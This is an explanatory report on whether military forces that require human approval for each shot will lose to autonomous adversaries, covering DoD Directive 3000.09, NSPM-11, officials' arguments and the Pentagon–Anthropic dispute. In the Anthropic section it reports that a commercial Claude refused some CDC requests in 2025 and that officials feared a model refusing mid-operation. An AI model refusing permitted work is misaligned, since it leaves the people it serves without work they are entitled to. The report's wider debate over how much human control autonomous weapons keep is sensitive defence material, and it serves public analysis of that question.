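# The argument that forces with a human in the loop will lose to autonomous adversaries

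## What the argument claims and what US policy requires

Several US commanders, Pentagon officials and members of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel Congress created in 2018 to study AI and defence, have argued that people decide too slowly to respond to the fastest modern attacks. Their examples are drone swarms, in which many drones coordinate with one another, and hypersonic weapons, missiles that manoeuvre within the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. They expect a side that waits for a person to approve each shot to lose to one that lets machines choose targets and fire. The dispute concerns autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reports that a growing number of states and non-governmental organisations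 want international rules or a ban on such weapons for ethical reasons. A government convinced that it would lose without these weapons is unlikely to sign such an agreement.

Set out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Some attacks will leave less time than a human decision needs.
2. An adversary will remove the human from its own weapons.
3. The faster side wins.
4. So a force that keeps a human in the loop loses.

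Premise 2 has official US backing. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump wrote that competitors were using AI and autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". The memorandum gives no examples, and having little regard for oversight falls short of deciding to let weapons fire without human involvement.

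Step 4 also doesn't follow from the premises, because premise 1 is about some attacks and step 4 is about a whole force. A navy might need automatic fire against a missile in its last seconds of flight and still have hours to decide whether to sink a ship over the horizon. Step 4 follows only if the fastest attacks decide the war, or if a force applies a single rule to all its weapons.

"Faster" is also ambiguous, since it can refer to the time between detecting a missile and firing at it or the time it takes to buy a new drone. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in a January 2026 speech, quoted in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), that the risks "of moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". He was complaining about staff and committee cycles that last months and years. Someone could agree with that complaint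 and still want a person to approve each shot.

People usually conclude from step 4 that the United States should loosen its requirements for human control. This conclusion also depends on a premise they seldom state, that the existing rules require a human to approve every shot. If the rules do not require this, a force could obey them in full and still fight at machine speed, meaning that it senses, decides and fires too fast for a person to approve each step. All four steps could then be true without giving a reason to change the rules.

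### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and firing. The Phalanx can illustrate all three of the usual terms for a person's role in it. The US Navy has used this Gatling gun since 1980 to defend ships against missiles and aircraft at close range. Horowitz (2025) writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a person normally controls the gun directly but can switch it to an automatic mode when more threats arrive than a person can track.

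A human is in the loop when a person must approve each engagement, meaning each attack on one target or one defined group of targets. For example, a ship's gun might track an incoming missile but wait for a sailor to approve the shot, then wait again for approval to fire at the next missile. If the sailor switches the gun to automatic, it selects and fires at each missile by itself while the sailor watches and can stop it. The human is then on the loop. If the gun is in automatic mode but nobody is at the console, or damage has cut off the stop control, no person can step in and the human is out of the loop.

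The gun is the same in each case, and moving from one case to the next may take seconds. A weapon's category depends as much on how a military chooses to use it as on its engineering. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone that Anduril has marketed as having an operator "on the loop". But the company's chief executive explained in a 2023 interview that the operator still made the final decision on whether to attack, which puts the human in the loop.

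The terms also leave out how much time the person has. A sailor on the loop has real control only if there is enough time to notice a mistake and stop the gun. All three cases also involve a human decision, since somebody had to turn on the automatic mode. That decision is an advance authorisation, which is made before the threat appears and lets a weapon engage a defined class of targets in a defined place and time.

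### Authorising, choosing and steering

Arguments about speed often conflate three decisions that a military can assign to different people or machines. A person authorises the attack, a person or machine chooses the target, and a person or machine then steers the weapon onto it.

With a wire-guided missile, people authorise the attack, pick the target and steer the missile. An ordinary homing missile steers itself after a commander authorises the attack and an operator picks the target. Just Security notes that the Switchblade 600, an attack drone that can loiter before it strikes, can also keep pursuing a target its operator has selected even if the data link fails.

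Horowitz goes a step further and imagines an air-to-air missile fired where communications have failed. A commander has authorised the use of force and a pilot launches the missile, which nobody can then call back. It searches with a computer-vision algorithm, selects an aircraft and destroys it. In a harder case, a commander sends a future uncrewed combat aircraft to attack enemy bombers, and it finds them and launches its own missiles. This aircraft selects both the target and the moment of firing, although a person has authorised the mission and remains accountable for it.

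Evidence for automating one decision may not justify automating another. Jamming is a good reason to let a weapon steer itself, but a weaker reason to let it choose the target, because a person can often choose before the link fails. A saturation attack, one with more simultaneous threats than a crew can handle one by one, may call for automatic target choice, but it doesn't follow that nobody should decide beforehand when the weapon may fire and at what. Opponents of autonomy can also confuse these decisions when they describe a weapon that chooses its own targets as though no person had authorised the attack.

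### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US rules are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon first issued in November 2012 and reissued in January 2023. The 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once switched on, can pick out and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". The definition includes weapons that an operator can override, so the Phalanx in automatic mode counts as autonomous whether or not a sailor is watching.

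The semi-autonomous weapon, one level below that, engages only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. This roughly corresponds to having a human in the loop. The group may be a particular flight of aircraft or formation of tanks, so one human choice can cover several shots. A general class, such as every tank of a certain model, is too broad to qualify. Just Security describes a less clear case, in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may then hunt for them one at a time.

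Designers must build both kinds of weapon so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to any use of force. The directive does not define "appropriate". US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment changes with the setting. Some other requirements are more concrete. The military must test weapons under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must finish its engagements within a time and area that match its commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator. Operators must have clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off.

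The directive does not require a human in the loop. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office wrote the 2023 text, confirms that the drafters left the phrase out on purpose. Horowitz says that human judgment means an informed human decision before the use of force, and that a commander can make that decision well before a weapon picks its target. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States did promise to keep a human "in the loop" for presidential decisions on using nuclear weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023), a critic of autonomous weapons, called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security problems that such weapons raise.

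The directive adds a senior review. Before an autonomous weapon enters formal development, the Pentagon's top officials for policy and for research and engineering must approve it, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before anyone fields it, the policy chief and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the top acquisition official. They check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment, that the weapon takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed it. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are certain defensive systems supervised by an operator. The review does not apply to research or prototypes, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it in cases of urgent military need.

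Outsiders can't easily tell how burdensome the review is. Before the 2023 revision, Horowitz confirmed to FedScoop, in *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*, that no part of the department had yet triggered the full process. The Pentagon has since disclosed little about which weapons have gone through it (DefenseScoop, 2023; DefenseScoop, 2026). The directive's text supports Horowitz's reading that an offensive, fully autonomous weapon is lawful under the directive once it has both approvals. Just Security reads the directive as meaning that the United States does not currently authorise such weapons, which may fairly describe what the military has fielded.

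The directive therefore does not require human approval for every shot, although the argument assumes, without saying so, that US rules do. Weaker versions of that assumption may still be true. Many people inside the Pentagon believed that the 2012 text banned autonomous weapons, and Horowitz argues that such myths have become real barriers because programme staff act on them. The remedy is to explain the existing rule more clearly. Commanders can also require approval of each shot through rules of engagement, which operators must follow under the directive, and can change those rules without rewriting the directive. Suppliers may also impose limits. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon retaliated, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves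 AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

Officials have prolonged the confusion. In June 2026 a defence official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That is wrong if the "loop" means the decision to take each shot, but closer to the truth if it includes everyone who approves a mission and sends forces into the field. Horowitz thinks much of the confusion comes from people switching between those two senses.

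### What changed in 2023

The 2023 revision did not change the general standard. It created a working group to support the senior reviews, added the AI ethics principles that the Pentagon had adopted in 2020, and clarified which office does what. Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role* (2023) reported that this clarification was an aim of the revision. Horowitz, then the official in charge, told reporters that the revision was "not a major policy change".

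The 2012 definition, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time, referred to a weapon that acts without further intervention by "a human operator". The 2023 version has only "an operator", but the meaning is the same because its glossary defines an operator as a person.

### The rewrite ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defense secretary) 90 days to update the directive and called for annual reviews after that. The memorandum orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed, which is closer to having a human on the loop than in the loop. It does not tell the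 Pentagon to drop the standard of human judgment or identify any part of the directive as a barrier.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected within a week. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards and rushed reviews could lead to friendly fire and kill civilians in countries that host US forces. Those countries might then withdraw basing or overflight rights. An adversary could also deliberately cause such an incident by manipulating a weapon the Pentagon had fielded hastily. These risks bear on premise 3, that the faster side wins, because friendly fire or the loss of bases could offset most of the advantage of speed. Gallego also doubted that 90 days was enough time for proper analysis, and asked Hegseth to answer six questions by 26 June. Hegseth's office had not replied when Gallego spoke to NOTUS later that month.

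Gallego had no draft to criticise, so the letter warned about what a rewrite might do. Horowitz told NOTUS he was less worried about the update because he trusted the military to want weapons that work, but he did see a case for Congress to write into law the human role in decisions about force.

The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. As of early December, the Pentagon did not appear to have published a revised directive, though it may have finished one. This report therefore tests the argument against the January 2023 version, the latest available to the public.

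Other parts of the Pentagon's plans have moved faster. Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, and a memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for it to begin initial operations, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Its stated mission is to build cheap uncrewed systems in large numbers. The office that helps teach the Pentagon's responsible-AI guidelines, which the directive also applies to weapons, has been slow to hire. It received permission to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled three of the posts by February 2026, according to NPR's report on a congressional audit.

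## The case that a force with a human in the loop will lose

People who make this argument differ in how much they claim. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) claimed in 2021 that people need help from AI to keep up with AI-enabled attacks. A force could accept that without changing any of its rules, and could still have a person approve every shot. Several generals and Pentagon officials have doubted that anyone could approve each shot against a hundred drones. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, went furthest in 2023 by saying that a side loses if a person even tries to intervene, which would leave the human with almost nothing to do.

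### The tank that waited

Kendall was the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer when he raised the problem at an Army conference in August 2016. American forces take care not to kill civilians, he said, and an enemy who worries less about this can "make decisions more quickly". He had recently seen an Israeli experiment in which a tank automatically detected incoming fire, turned its turret and aimed its gun, then waited for a person to pull the trigger. "It would take nothing to automate firing back, nothing," he said, according to Breaking Defense's *Should US Unleash War Robots?* He expected others to automate firing, and said the United States would be at a "fundamental disadvantage" if it did not.

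Kendall was describing two sources of speed. An army that stops checking for civilians saves the time the checks take, whether a person or a machine does the shooting, but a law-abiding army can't skip those checks. Automating the tank's trigger saves only the moment between aiming and firing, and a law-abiding army could do that too, while strictly limiting where its tanks may fire back.

Kendall also described US policy as requiring "meaningful human control" over lethal systems. Directive 3000.09 requires only appropriate human judgment, so the rules handicapped the United States less than he suggested.

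Army leaders at the conference objected that robots might shoot civilians. General David Perkins, who ran the Army's training and doctrine, pointed out that nobody can call back an artillery shell once it has been fired, even if a school bus drives into its path. Commanders therefore work out beforehand where civilians are likely to be and when the guns may fire. Perkins would have put more autonomous weapons through the same process, though he admitted it was lengthy. Under such rules, Kendall's tank could fire back at once, and a person would still have decided when it may do so. A Pentagon spokesman later said that Kendall had described a risk and had not proposed a change of policy.

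Kendall was partly arguing with his superior, Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work, who expected people and machines together to make better decisions than machines alone. Kendall thought Work might be right for now, but said he didn't know "how long it will be true".

### Hyperwar

The most sweeping version of the argument is "On Hyperwar", a 2017 article by the retired Marine general John Allen and Amir Husain, the head of the AI company SparkCognition. Hyperwar is their name for a war in which machines make most of the decisions. They expect people to provide "broad, high-level inputs" while machines plan, carry out the plan and adapt it, making thousands of decisions along the way.

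Their reasoning starts from the OODA loop, a model of combat by the US Air Force colonel John Boyd. Each side repeatedly observes, orients itself, decides and acts, and the faster side forces the other to react to a situation that has already changed. Husain said in an interview with C4ISRNET (2017), a defence technology news site, that AI would shorten this cycle until it was "almost impossible to keep humans in the loop in most places".

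Husain (2021), in *AI is Shaping the Future of War*, gave an example of how a machine might exploit its speed. A planner divides a battlefield into a grid and compares the strength of the two sides in every cell. The comparison changes whenever a unit moves, and it depends on the weapon, because a hypersonic missile can affect more cells in a few minutes than a tank can. An AI could keep recalculating thousands of cells and send small groups of drones wherever they would have the advantage. A much larger army with a slower decision cycle would then be outmatched at each point that mattered, and Husain thought it would be unable "to contend or respond".

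This is a thought experiment, and it assumes that the AI knows where the enemy is. It also shows only that people can't do the calculations, which is a reason to give a commander a computer. To show that the commander can't approve the resulting attacks, Husain would need to say how long each opening lasts, because a person can approve an attack in ten minutes but not in two seconds.

Husain's real examples don't settle this either. An AI beat a human F-16 pilot in a simulated dogfight contest that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held in 2020, although Husain acknowledged that some people questioned whether the rules were fair. Dogfights reward quick reactions, but most of a war isn't dogfighting. Husain also counted the drone attack on the Saudi oil facility at Abqaiq as a prediction come true. An oil facility doesn't move, so the attackers could choose it long before launch, and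 a slow human decision would not have hurt their attack.

Husain has a commercial interest in the subject. The 2021 article includes a request for the Pentagon to pay small AI companies faster and with less red tape. In 2017 he was more cautious than the word "hyperwar" suggests. He warned that too little human control, too soon, would put safety at risk, and he expected that a person might still have to pull the trigger for the foreseeable future, especially in peacetime and small conflicts.

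### A hundred drones

Other officials based the argument on the number of targets. Michael Griffin, then the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told a Washington conference in April 2018 that a small group of drones had attacked a Russian air base in Syria that January. He said weapons under human direction could handle a few drones, "but can they deal with 103?" He doubted they could, and then asked the same question about 1,000.

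Griffin was worried about a saturation attack, in which a crew might have enough time to deal with any one drone but not with all of them. He didn't say that automatic weapons would stop them all. According to the Center for Public Integrity, he thought there was "no provable, optimal scheme" for defending against swarms and that the Pentagon might have to settle for a fairly good one.

In January 2021, General John Murray, who led the Army's modernisation command, said in remarks quoted by Warrior Maven that a person might have to make the first decision to defend against a swarm, but "I'm just not sure that any human can keep up" after that. That first decision would in effect authorise the rest of the defence in advance.

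That April, Murray gave the fuller example of a swarm of a hundred drones, some armed and others scouting, jamming or directing the rest. He asked whether a person could pick out the ones that mattered and "make 100 individual engagement decisions", according to Asia Times. By the time the swarm was three kilometres away, he said, nobody would have "30 seconds to stand around a mapboard".

Murray's mapboard came from his own career. *Artificial Intelligence, Lawyers And Laws Of War* (Breaking Defense, 2021) reported that commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan discussed strikes around a map with a military lawyer always present. A swarm three kilometres away may well leave no time for that discussion, but one trained operator might still have time to approve a computer's plan to shoot at everything in a marked patch of sky. Murray's point about a hundred separate decisions is stronger, because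 even a quick operator would need to make them one after another.

Murray expected that people would be unable to keep up only in "nuanced cases", Inside Defense reported. He questioned whether a human in the loop was necessary when the target was an unmanned machine, such as a drone, but wanted a human in the decision whenever the target was a person.

He also described an exercise that counts against the broader argument. In the Army's Project Convergence trials in autumn 2020, AI found possible targets in satellite images and passed them to artillery batteries. The process took tens of seconds instead of the usual tens of minutes, even though a person still approved each order before it went to the guns. Nearly all of the time saved came from finding targets and moving data. An enemy that removed the person would save only part of the remaining seconds, which would matter a great deal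 against an incoming missile but much less against a supply depot.

The commission, whose vice chair was Work, gave a milder warning than Murray's, also in 2021. NSCAI's *Final Report* calls it "an invitation to disaster" to defend without AI against adversaries who use AI at machine speed. People could not keep up with drone swarms, missile attacks or cyberattacks "without the assistance of AI-enabled machines". A warship would meet the commission's demand if a computer tracked and ranked the threats while a sailor approved each shot, and the commissioners expected AI to complement people in many military uses.

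In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, NSCAI reported "little evidence" that US competitors had equally rigorous procedures for designing autonomous weapons responsibly and using them lawfully. This gives some support to the idea that adversaries will be less careful, but a country with weak procedures may still have a person decide when to fire, for instance because its leaders don't trust the machine. The commission also opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, which it considered neither feasible nor in the US interest.

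### "If the human is in the loop, you will lose"

Kendall made the strongest form of the argument on 2 December 2023 at the Reagan National Defense Forum, an annual meeting of politicians, officers and defence executives. He called time the critical factor on the battlefield and said AI would do complicated things faster and more accurately than people. "If the human is in the loop, you will lose," he said, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success*. He said people could still supervise the AI, "but if you try to intervene you are going to lose".

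Read literally, Kendall's claim that stopping the weapon means defeat is false. An operator who sees a gun turning towards a friendly aircraft should intervene, and loses nothing by doing so. The claim would also seem to leave the person on the loop with little purpose, since they are there to stop the weapon if necessary. They might still notice a fault and have engineers correct it before the next battle. It is more defensible to say that a person who keeps correcting a faster and more accurate machine will usually make things worse.

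Kendall's reason was that machines react faster than humans. That matters most in a duel, where two sides can shoot at each other and the first accurate shot wins. He didn't limit the claim to duels, so people can quote the sentence as though it covered a whole force.

General David Allvin, the Air Force chief of staff, also called for speed at a separate session of the same conference. But he said the future lay in people and machines working as a team, and he wanted algorithms to support analysts so that they could do what only people can and "make that human decision".

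After leaving office in 2025, Kendall attached a condition to his view. Air Force Times' *'Let the AI do it'* quotes him as saying that the military should let AI decide whom to kill once it does so better than a person, "But you got to be confident of that." That confidence would have to come from testing. This argument is about accuracy, so it could apply even when there is plenty of time.

Kendall supported this claim with a flight he had taken in an F-16 under AI control, against an aircraft flown by an experienced pilot. Both aircraft lost height as they turned hard against each other. Each time Kendall's reached the minimum altitude of 10,000 feet, the AI pulled it up and resumed the manoeuvre. He judged the AI at least as good as the best pilots and expected it to beat a tired or inexperienced one. The flight is good evidence that an AI can manoeuvre an aircraft in a dogfight, but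 both aircraft were friendly, so it did not test the separate skill of choosing the right target.

Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, the head of the Army's Space and Missile Defense Command, made a more practical case in August 2025. He expected drone swarms to become large enough to overwhelm current defences. He wanted a system that could identify a threat and then "auto-select the right interceptor", and added, "We will push the boundaries on that, because we have to." Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says* interpreted this as shooting down drones without human involvement. Gainey's quoted words are narrower, because a computer can select an interceptor and leave the decision to fire to an operator. He also thought that adding sensors, intelligence and people was more important than relying only on autonomous weapons.

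### Emil Michael and Anthropic

Emil Michael, who holds Griffin's old post at the Pentagon, used the argument in a contract dispute with the AI company Anthropic. Until early 2026, Anthropic's model, Claude, was the only one authorised for classified work (Ma, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*, 2026). Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) in the lawsuit that followed.

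Michael gave his side in two interviews published on 6 March 2026, a week after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. He said he had spent three months presenting scenarios to Anthropic. In one, which he described to Pirate Wires (2026), hundreds of drones descend at night on a military base where everyone is asleep, and no person could fight them off, but an AI-guided laser could. He asked on the *All-In* podcast "who could oppose" such a laser.

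In another scenario, the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. Michael said a human operator might be unable to tell by eye what they were shooting at, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. He was talking about Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield, which would put some weapons in orbit. AI might distinguish a warhead from a decoy and choose which weapon to use. Michael thought the risk was low because the fight would take place in space, against an object that was already attacking.

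Michael said Anthropic offered one exception for the missile and another for the drone swarm. He refused to work that way. On the podcast, he said "I can't predict for the next 20 years" what the military might use AI for, and he told Pirate Wires that he couldn't know every exception a department of three million people would need. An unnamed Pentagon official had made the same complaint to Semafor in February: "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." According to Michael, Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms.

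His scenarios favour the argument about as much as any could. Time is short, the targets are missiles and drones with nobody aboard, and a person may add little. Murray had already suggested that the Army might not need a human in the loop for such targets, and Directive 3000.09 exempts some supervised defensive systems from its senior review.

Michael relied on a different argument to get from these cases to every lawful use. He said that nobody could list the military's future needs in advance. That is a fair reason for a customer to reject a supplier's list of permitted uses, but it is no reason to think that people will be too slow in uses nobody has thought of yet.

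The Pentagon's public position was also less clear than Michael's. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said on 26 February that the department had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons. Michael said on the podcast that he needed a partner on autonomy "because someday it'll be real". Parnell may have meant current plans and Michael later ones.

Anthropic disputes parts of Michael's account, above all his claim about what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said about the missile attack. Michael told Pirate Wires that Anthropic would consider an exception but wanted a call each time the military needed one. He later testified that the exchange took place on 4 December 2025 and that the Pentagon would have had to call the company "in real time". An Anthropic spokesman called the accusation "patently false" (Albergotti, 2026, *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile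 attacks*). The spokesman added that every draft of the company's contract language "would enable our models to support missile defense and similar uses". Michael replied that 20 people in the room could confirm his version. A defence official gave a different version in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* (2026), in which the scenario involved an intercontinental ballistic missile and the meeting was in January.

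It matters who is right because needing a supplier's permission during a 90-second attack would be far worse than needing an operator's. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought to restrict operational decisions beyond its usage policy. It also found that the company could not see the military's prompts and could not alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it. These findings fit what Anthropic says it proposed in writing, though they can't rule out a careless remark in the meeting.

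Michael also feared that Claude itself might refuse an instruction. After US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, Anthropic asked the contractor Palantir whether the forces had used Anthropic's AI. Anthropic has called the question routine, but Michael said it made him wonder what would happen if "some refusal happened" in the next such operation and left troops at risk. A milder case had occurred in 2025, when a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic then worked with the government to fix the problem. A refusal by the software could waste the 90 seconds, as a slow operator could. The military can look for such failures beforehand, and the court noted that the military tests each new Claude model before approving it for operations.

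Anthropic's main reply was that leading AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" (Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). But Amodei also wrote that such weapons might "prove critical" to national defence, and said Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon make the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted. He called partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy.

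Amodei and Kendall disagree less than their best-known statements suggest, since both would let a machine choose targets once people had good reason to trust it. Amodei claimed that the models of early 2026 had not reached that point. Michael's best answer was that mistakes in space do little harm. An interceptor that hits a decoy in orbit is wasted, although the real warhead may then get through. A laser that mistakes a friendly helicopter for a drone kills the crew, so the laser needs to be more reliable than the argument from speed alone suggests. The scenarios also don't show that either weapon needs a model like Claude, and the Phalanx gun has defended ships automatically for decades without one.

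### A switch that anyone could hide

Kendall returned to the subject in *Lethal Autonomy*, a book published in July 2026. He has worked as a vice president of the arms maker Raytheon and, unpaid, as a human rights lawyer, according to Simon & Schuster (2026). An excerpt from the book, *Frank Kendall on the trouble with banning autonomous weapons*, gives a better reason than his earlier speeches did for expecting adversaries to remove the human from the loop.

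A modern weapon can detect a target, track it and aim automatically while it waits for a person's approval. The approval is often just a digital signal that closes a switch, so a country could promise to keep a person in charge and secretly let its software close the switch instead. To catch this, inspectors would need detailed designs and more access than Kendall thinks any country would grant. He also doubts that a treaty could separate defensive weapons from offensive ones. Some states and armed groups, he writes, "will not hesitate" to use lethal autonomy, whatever the ethical concerns.

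On this view, American planners don't need proof that an adversary has removed the human, because it could do so quickly and without anyone noticing. This is a good reason to prepare for such an enemy, but it also makes it less urgent for the United States to remove the human first. If the change only takes flipping a switch, US forces could build and test the automatic mode, keep requiring a person's approval in normal use, and drop that requirement if a war showed it was making them lose battles. The risk is that they would find this out in the opening hours, after losing ships or bases they could not replace.

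Kendall would rely on punishment instead of a ban. He argues that designers, testers, buyers, commanders and political leaders should have a legal duty to make sure an autonomous weapon obeys the law of war, and that a named official might certify each one, much as regulators certify aircraft. He also suggests that the law might tolerate less harm to civilians from these weapons than from others. People would have to carry out almost all of these duties before the fighting starts. If intervening means losing, as Kendall said in 2023, a commander who sees the weapon make a mistake can't be expected to stop it, though the commander could still be held responsible for sending it.

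## The case for setting human control according to the task

Several officials and officers accept that nobody can approve each shot against a hundred drones, but reject the conclusion that a force with a human in the loop will lose. They would let machines fire by themselves where time is short and mistakes do little harm, and keep human approval where there is time for it. So their disagreement with Kendall is about which tasks are fast enough to need automatic fire.

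### People and machines together

Robert Work held an early form of this view. According to Kendall's account in Breaking Defense, Work expected people with machines to make better decisions than machines alone. As deputy defense secretary, Work stressed autonomy in the Third Offset, a Pentagon strategy for preserving the US lead in military technology, so he wanted many of the same machines as Kendall. But Kendall warned that as computers improved, "the trend is certainly against us".

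If Work is right, the slower side can win. A crew that takes two seconds longer to fire but wastes fewer missiles on decoys may beat a faster machine, though probably not in the last seconds of an incoming missile's flight.

General Murray, who doubted that people could keep up with swarms, also doubted that they were better than machines at recognising targets. According to Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026), he recalled that the Army could judge a young soldier ready to serve as a tank gunner after he correctly identified 80 percent of a set of vehicle flash cards as friend or foe. Experimental algorithms reached about 98.8 percent on recognition tasks. These figures compare a person alone with a machine alone, so they don't test Work's claim about the two together. A gunner who checked only the algorithm's least confident answers might catch some of its errors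 or might add new ones. Flash cards also leave out smoke, camouflage and an enemy trying to fool the algorithm.

Three Army leaders responded to Kendall at the 2016 conference. Patrick Murphy, the Army's undersecretary and an Iraq veteran, said that American soldiers' concern for civilians was "not something we're going to compromise". General Dennis Via, who ran Army Materiel Command, added that the rules of war still applied. Neither addressed Kendall's point that this care takes time, and an army can keep to its values and still lose. General Perkins addressed it by comparing autonomous weapons to an artillery shell, which nobody can call back. Gunners take care before they fire, so it causes no delay once the shell is in the air.

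The comparison works better for some weapons than for others. A shell lands roughly where the gunners aimed it, usually within a minute or two, but an autonomous weapon searches for a target. Kendall gave an intermediate example, a missile that searches a few hundred square metres, picks out an armoured vehicle and attacks it, and asked whether that counted as meaningful human control. A commander who knows that only one armoured vehicle is in that area has decided nearly as much as a gunner has. If the missile could search a whole city for an hour, the commander would have decided much less, because nobody could know what it would find.

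Breaking Defense suggested that engineers might program the rules of engagement into a weapon, since they resemble a program's if-then rules. The hard part is recognising when the "if" is true. Kendall cited an image-recognition program that had described a baby holding a toothbrush as a boy with a baseball bat. A weapon programmed to fire only at armed men could follow its rule exactly and still kill an unarmed one.

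### Paparo's rule

In December 2025, Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of US Indo-Pacific Command, suggested setting human control according to how offensive or defensive a task is. He was speaking at the annual forum where Kendall had said two years earlier that a side with a human in the loop would lose. "Don't lose human agency over the offensive operations," Paparo said, according to the unofficial transcript of the Reagan National Defense Forum's *Deterrence by Design* (2025). The more defensive the task, he added, the more a force should rely on machines "to parry blows".

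Paparo, whose command would do most of the fighting in a war with China, wanted AI to help it decide faster and lose fewer people and less equipment. He also said that a force shouldn't send a person to do something a machine could do.

His rule makes sense because defence and attack usually differ in other ways too. The attacker chooses when to strike, so the defender has less time to react. A missile's course towards a ship also largely identifies it as a target, and it has nobody aboard. An attacker can often study a target for days, and there may be people in or near it.

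But these differences don't always hold. Defensive weapons can also kill people by mistake. In two incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence batteries fired on coalition aircraft and killed three crew members. An attack can also be urgent, for example when a mobile missile launcher is about to drive out of sight. In a dogfight, each pilot is attacking and defending at once.

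Paparo's own plans include actions that are both defensive and offensive. He wanted AI to help "destroy the enemy's ability to see and sense", so that the enemy's weapons would miss. Destroying a coastal radar protects American ships, but it is also an attack on the enemy's territory and may kill the radar's crew. A commander who called the strike defence could leave it to a machine. Kendall's doubt that a treaty could separate defensive weapons from offensive ones matters less here, because Paparo was giving guidance to his own side and didn't need foreign inspectors to agree.

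### One decision for a whole raid

NSCAI based the level of human control on the conditions of an engagement rather than on whether the task is offensive or defensive. The commission wanted human judgment in any decision to take a life, but thought a person could remain accountable without overseeing every step. Once someone authorises an engagement against a target or group of targets, the weapon may complete later steps automatically. The number of steps depends on how predictable the weapon's behaviour and the results are, how serious the threat is, and how much time there is. A weapon operating for a long period in a city might need authorisation more often than a similar one under water or in space, where conditions change less and fewer people are at risk.

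Suppose forty drones are flying towards a warship at 50 metres per second and the ship's radar detects them 20 kilometres away. They will arrive in 400 seconds. If an officer needs ten seconds to check and approve each shot, the fortieth approval comes just as the drones reach the ship, leaving no time to shoot again at any that were missed. If the officer instead spends one minute approving fire at the whole group, the ship has 340 seconds left for shooting.

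In that minute, the officer marks out a wedge of sky and authorises fire for the next ten minutes at anything in it that is small, low and closing on the ship. Over open sea, that description fits the drones and very little else, so there is little uncertainty about what the guns will hit. The main danger is that they might hit the ship's own helicopter as it returns, so the officer must first send it round another way. The drones could cripple a ship with hundreds of people aboard, while a shot at the wrong drone only wastes ammunition. The shortage of time is another reason to let the guns fire automatically.

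The commission also wanted designers to include, where feasible and necessary, points at which the weapon must wait for a person to review its status and authorise its next action. On this ship, the guns might stop when the ten minutes are up, and wait for a new decision if something larger or higher flies into the wedge.

Suppose the same drones are heading for an air base on the edge of a city. The officer has just as little time, but an airliner might be landing through the wedge, and missed shots could fall on houses. The officer still has a reason to allow automatic fire, because time is short, but now also has a reason to approve each shot, because of the uncertainty. NSCAI doesn't say how to weigh the two. The officer might authorise a narrower wedge for two minutes at a time and accept that some drones will get through. Another officer could read the same guidance and decide differently.

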